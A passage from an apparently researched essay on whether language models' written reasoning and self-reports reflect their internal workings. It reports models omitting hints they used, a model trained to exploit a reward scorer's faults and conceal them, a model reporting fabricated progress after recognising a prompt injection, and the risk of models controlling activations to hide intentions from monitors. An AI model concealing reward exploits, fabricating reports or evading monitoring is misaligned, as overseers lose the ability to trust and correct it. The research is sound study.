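In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. But a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, so it may leave out the hint along with the rest.

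Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. The man who ordered spinach for his health gave a correct reason without mentioning his mother, and a model's reasoning might omit what prompted a step but describe the step correctly. This defence is less convincing when the reasoning argues for a wrong answer that the model would not have given without the hint. What a model mentions may depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young also cites evidence that training a model only on whether its final answers score well can make it use hints more while hardly ever mentioning them.

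### Whether the written steps do any work

A chain of thought could mention every hint and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the question affects the answer through the written reasoning or by bypassing it. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the model gives the same answer anyway, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the text. According to Young, researchers who ran these tests on Claude models found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

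*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Some researchers think a chain of thought is better understood as a place to store intermediate results than as a message to a reader. Like a shopkeeper's sums on an envelope, it may be essential to getting the answer yet explain very little to anyone else.

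Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's answer to a math problem. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When they suppressed the features involved, the model became less likely to write 0.8, and when they changed the user's answer, its written steps led to the new one. When the problem needed the square root of 64 instead, the model calculated it correctly and reached the right answer whatever the user had suggested.

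### What a model can put into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition did not match the features that did the adding. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal representations that a model can report. For each token, they wanted the pattern of activations that generally makes a model more likely to write that token, now or later. They used 1,000 samples of text to calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final ones:

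J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

A method called the Jacobian lens applies *J* to a set of activations and converts the result into scores. These scores give a list of words that the model is ready to use, though it may never write them.

They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the name, the lens showed "soccer", and the model wrote "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, it wrote "Rugby". They had defined the patterns by their effect on what the model writes, so this is not very surprising. It is more surprising that the patterns typically carried only 6–7% of the variation in the activations that represented a concept. Swapping that part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

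The same patterns affect steps that never appear in the text. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" and the model answered 8. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, it answered 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% for Haiku 4.5.

Other tasks don't use these patterns. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

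The model could also continue a text with line breaks in the right places while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. Unlike a fielder, who uses her angle of gaze without being able to describe it, the model could report the number when asked.

When the researchers suppressed the strongest of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and classified text well. In a summary of the research, Anthropic describes it as interacting normally. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell, and dropped almost to zero when the suppression covered the most layers. It did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly, which is further evidence that written reasoning can help a model reach its answer.

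For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. These are results, like the mother's maiden name in Miller's example. The features for "a sum near 92" and "a sum ending in 5" are part of how a model gets such a result, and neither has a one-word name. That may be one reason Claude 3.5 Haiku did not mention them, though nobody has tested this directly.

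Gurnee and colleagues compare the reportable patterns to the contents of a global workspace, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache discuss that question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They also asked one of the researchers questions before publication, and Anthropic revised the report partly in response.

### Which reasons for human opacity carry over

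The reason that applies best to language models is that skills can lie in the strengths of connections. Nobody gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a rule for estimating a sum and looking up its last digit, just as nobody gave the simulated fielder a rule about its angle of gaze. Lack of feedback also applies, because a model that describes the school method still gets 95, so getting the sum right doesn't correct the description.

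Models also seem to hold only a limited amount of reportable content at once. About 25 of the lens patterns were typically active at a time, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point. It is less clear whether models contain specialised systems like Fodor's modules. Gurnee and colleagues found a lot of processing outside the reportable patterns, but did not show that separate systems carry it out and pass on only their results.

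Fading traces matter much less for a language model, because it can draw on activations from much earlier in a text, as long as an earlier layer computed them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it got its sum, some of the activations from the addition were still available to it, but its explanation did not reflect them.

Training can affect a model's explanation of itself much as a wish to avoid a painful truth can affect a person's, even if the model has no such wish. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers. The training penalised it for referring to these faults, and the model did not mention them when people asked. But a feature representing the faults was active in all 100 conversations that Lindsey and colleagues examined.

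### Recording and altering activations

The main difference from people is that researchers with full access to a model can record its activations, then run it again on the same text with one internal pattern changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital, although the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

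Researchers who use this method learn about the model from the outside, as a fielder learns about her own catch by watching a film of it. The method can reveal things that the model doesn't say, but it doesn't show that the model can introspect. In one test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on how language models work and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its team in that field. The model ignored the results and reported progress that it had made up. While it was processing the results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". A "prompt injection" is text that someone plants to manipulate a model. The model had apparently recognised the results as a trick, though it didn't mention them in its reply.

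Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts cover a small part of what the model does. Their stand-in copies the original network imperfectly and cannot show why a model attends to one part of a text and not another, so they could not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the user's 4. Researchers name each feature by looking at texts in which it is active, and a plausible name may be wrong. Suppressing the feature and checking what changes is a good safeguard, but it tests only the effects that researchers thought to look for.

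The Jacobian lens has other limits. It shows single tokens, so it may miss an idea that has no short name, and it doesn't show how the ideas it lists are related. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing reportable or the lens can't read them. Finding "fake" in a model's activations is therefore stronger evidence than not finding it. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might not show up in the lens, just as line length didn't when the model was only deciding where to break lines.

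## Tests of whether language models can report their internal states

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether language models can report their internal states. The groups disagree about whether language models introspect, partly because they define introspection differently.

### Four definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a broad definition under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. They apply this definition to two conversations with Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its writing process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They don't count this as introspection, because Gemini can't read aloud and was most likely imitating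 what human writers say about their work.

In the second, they asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, a setting whose higher values make the choice of each token more random. Gemini described its recent answers as consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. The temperature had affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate, so they accept this as a minimal case of introspection. By the same definition, learning that you are angry by looking in a mirror would also seem to be introspection.

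Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make a similar objection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly say that he has a fever, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. If an outsider can find out with no more computation, there is little point in asking the model.

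They also repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always said their temperature was high after writing a "crazy" sentence on request, and low after writing a "factual" one. The models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same sentence. The reports therefore seem to have come from the style of the text. But temperature is a hard test because it is applied only after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct access to it.

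Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have changed with it.
3. Internality: the state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

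A language model can report its internal state correctly without having recognised that state first. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then writes "love". The answer is true, but the stimulation alone could have produced it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection. The model must have privileged access, so that nobody could work out the answer from the input alone. It must also represent something about its own internal states, which they call second-order computation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be very reliable, but the rule doesn't represent the activations as its own states.

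The table applies the four definitions to three imaginary cases.

| What the model does | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly guesses its temperature from its own text | Introspection | No | No; fails internality | No |
| Works out an answer internally and correctly reports its second letter | Introspection | Only if an outsider could not find out as cheaply | Fourth criterion in doubt | No; privileged access is not enough |
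| Correctly reports a change whenever its activations exceed a certain size | Introspection | Only if an outsider could not find out as cheaply | Fourth criterion in doubt | No |

### Models as observers of other models

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran an observer comparison in which both the subject and the observer were language models:

1. They recorded how one model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, responded to many short prompts.
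2. They trained that model to answer questions about its responses. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, the second letter of its response would be "u".
3. They trained a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same facts about the first.
4. They tested how well each predicted the first model's responses to new sets of prompts, without writing out any reasoning.

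Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, although generally more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More training examples did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by training it on a thousand responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating facts it had memorised about itself.

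This resembles the study of homes and films, in which people described their own priorities better than observers could. But Llama was predicting what it would write, not explaining how it would come to write it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its output by simulating itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then picking out the second letter. A man can similarly predict his order at a restaurant by imagining the menu, without knowing why he prefers the fish.

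Self-simulation would explain why the models failed when the response was long. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", which matters more to users. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

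Anyone can find out how Llama would complete a sentence by asking it to complete it. Self-simulation therefore hardly seems to count as introspection when judged by the amount of computation required, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite this study as evidence of privileged access.

GPT-4o may also have been a poor observer because it is so different from Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with near twins. Some of their 21 models differed only in the random numbers that their developers had used to start the training. The researchers took pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured how much more likely a model was to write one than the other:

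direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Researchers also asked a language model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured its answer. If the model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should have followed the preferences in those probabilities more closely than they followed the preferences of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no sign of this. One model's answers matched another's preferences better when the two models were more alike, and a model matched itself no better than that similarity would predict.

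A nearly identical model is a much fairer comparison than an unrelated one, though if the two are very similar, the original has little room to predict its own behaviour better than the other does. The results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models predicted themselves poorly until they were trained on the task. Perhaps language models don't usually use information about their own tendencies but can learn to do so for simple questions.

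### Reporting what mattered in a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about something closer to the reasons behind a choice. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training never mentioned the weights, and the models couldn't guess them from common sense because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

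The researchers used a new set of choices to estimate the weights that the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the reports and the weights the trained models used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without training on the choices | .10 | −.01 |
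| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After also practising accurate reports about other characters | .74 | .75 |

The models could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because the choices were in other conversations. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models observed themselves deciding, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports may draw on stored knowledge. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also teach it to describe itself as liking them, just as a man who has viewed dozens of flats may know that he dislikes basements without recalling any particular viewing. The original models are also weak observers, since they had seen none of the choices, while each observer in the study of homes and films had seen a hundred.

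### Planting a concept

The tests so far compare what a model reports with how it behaves. Concept injection compares the report with an activation pattern that the researchers have added themselves. Lindsey used it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. What remained was a pattern for "bread".
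2. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, he added the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and answered it:

   new activations = original activations + strength × pattern

4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.
5. Another model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

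Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer and strength. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. One was that injecting a pattern might make a model more likely to say yes to anything, but it did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Another was that the model might be biased towards talking about the injected concept, such as bread, and claim to detect a thought so that it could. But when he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of trials. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

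In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional. People in the choice blindness experiments accepted a photograph they had not chosen because little in their memory contradicted it, whereas Lindsey had planted a false trace that agreed with the word. The result is evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to answer the question, and that a false trace can mislead it.

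### What a rate of 20% means

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 trials, half of them with an injection, and the model says no on every trial where it doesn't succeed:

| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 20 | 80 |
| No injection | 0 | 100 |

If the model says no, there is still a 44% chance (80 in 180) that the experimenter injected something, compared with 50% before the model answered, so a no is very weak evidence that nothing was injected. A yes is much stronger evidence of an injection. Even if the true false-alarm rate were about 3%, roughly the highest rate compatible with finding no false alarms in 100 trials, 20 out of every 23 yeses would be right.

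These figures apply only to this experiment and don't mean that Claude can report a fifth of what happens inside it. Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best and told the model what to expect. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. In ordinary use, nobody injects concepts into models, and a model that detects "bread" may still describe incorrectly how it adds two numbers.

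Even a successful answer may be partly made up. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness but also called it "overly intense", which nobody can check. Lindsey says he did not directly demonstrate the fourth criterion, and he leaves open whether the models have experiences. These two models' results may not hold for newer Claude models.

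### Something odd, perhaps an apple

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detecting an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9% of the trials they could score but named the right concept on at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

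When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess. If the models had some information about the concept the researchers had injected, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things. Qwen is almost certain to say "apple" when simply asked to name a word.

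The correct names may not show much insight either. Adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed anything. Lederman and Mahowald also put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Theyиargue that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up a plausible explanation of what it is, which they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human introspection. A woman who wakes up uneasy and decides she must be worried about work may be doing the same.

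Even the detection results have some problems. At many layers, Qwen was as ready to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its "yes" answers at those layers may just reflect the wording of the prompt. At the better layers, it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, but it also gave some absurd answers, such as saying in 29% of trials with one setting that it felt as though it had hands.

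### Injected thoughts and strange instructions

Singh and colleagues ask what a model detects when it detects an injection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

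Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they often reported an injection on the new trials too. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection". Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also succeeded with two answers and failed with three. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

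This is good evidence that these models can't tell where an unusual state came from, but weaker evidence that they don't notice the state. Telling whether a thought came from an injection or from the prompt requires knowing its cause, and the man who was snappish after a bad night's sleep could know he was irritated without knowing why. Singh and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their source, and that a model could tell the two sources apart without monitoring itself at all. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's experiment doesn't establish introspection in their strong sense.

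### How the detection works

If behaviour can't settle whether a model monitors its own states, its inner workings might. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection of injected concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found two stages:

1. Soon after the injection, some features become more active the further the activations have moved from normal. Different concepts activate different features. The researchers call them evidence carriers.
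2. These suppress other features in later layers, called gates, which normally make the model answer no. Once they weaken the gates enough, the model can say yes.

Mostly separate parts of the network name the concept, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found from behaviour alone.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from a late stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42%) as when there was one (about 40%). In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, which its developers released at several stages of training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

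Macar and colleagues also removed the part of Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. At one injection strength, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that models can detect far more than they usually report. Under the mathematics that Phillips applied to blindsight, if the responses follow normal curves, the higher rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold for reporting could report only 10.8% of injections. It would then raise a false alarm about once in 850 trials, which an experiment could easily record as zero. So removing the tendency to refuse may have made Gemma report injections more readily without making it any better at detecting them.

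Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more precise task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten words in a prompt and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

| | Correct word when there was an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
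|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The researchers had picked concepts that the models located well in earlier trials, so the rates for other concepts would probably be lower. The models were less successful when the researchers wrote the concepts' names in the list instead of injecting them, which suggests that an unusual word in the text is not enough to explain the results.

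Much of the model's reporting depended on two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router heads" affected which word it chose. When the researchers made the router heads attend to the wrong place, the model often gave the label of the wrong word.

Zou and colleagues count a model's detection of an internal change as introspection if the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and doesn't merely translate the change into an answer. They reject the idea that anomaly detection and introspection are mutually exclusive.

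Both circuits provide good evidence that the reports depend on the model's internal states. It is less clear that they would satisfy Singh and colleagues, because an evidence carrier that weakens a gate resembles a more complicated version of their rule for reporting altered activations. Finding the right word takes more than a general sense that something is odd, but a set of simple detectors could do it, just as a smoke alarm in each room of a building can show where the fire is. The circuits do more than repeat what is in the prompt, but probably too little to count as an inner sense that recognises thoughts as thoughts.

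### Learning to change a hidden state

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues claimed that models could report and control their activations. They sorted sentences about good and bad behaviour into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. They showed the model examples from each group and asked it to classify new sentences, which it did fairly well. Singh and colleagues found that a simple program could do at least as well using only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer. When they based the groups on a pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always picking the larger group. The original models may therefore have just noticed that one group contained kind acts and the other unkind ones.

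The claim about control has a similar weakness. The model could succeed without access to its activations by writing a new sentence in the style of either group, because a kind sentence produces the activations that go with kind sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by having a model write the same sentence 50 times, with a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt. Depending on the condition, the score was higher when the model's activations looked more like those for a positive sentence, higher when they looked more like those for a negative one, or random. The researchers asked the model to make the score as high as possible but never said what it measured. The method comes from experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by trying to make a circle on a screen grow, without knowing what makes it grow.

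One study tested two Llama and two Qwen models on sentences about feelings, morals and facts. For the sentences about feelings, middle-layer activations became more positive over time in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded negative activations. Some comparisons between conditions were statistically significant, but the effects were small and varied between models and types of sentence.

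Lindsey found that Claude models could change their activations to some extent. When he told them to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the activation pattern for aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about them. But his instruction named the concept, so the models did not have to discover which internal state to change.

A model that could control its activations might hide dangerous intentions from anyone monitoring them, so the results of Aoki and colleagues are mildly reassuring about the four models they tested. But the program that produced the scores classified only about 73% of sentences correctly, which made the scores noisy, and 50 attempts may be too few to learn from. The models' failure to control their activations is also weak evidence about whether they can report their states, since a person can know that she is anxious and still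 be unable to calm down.
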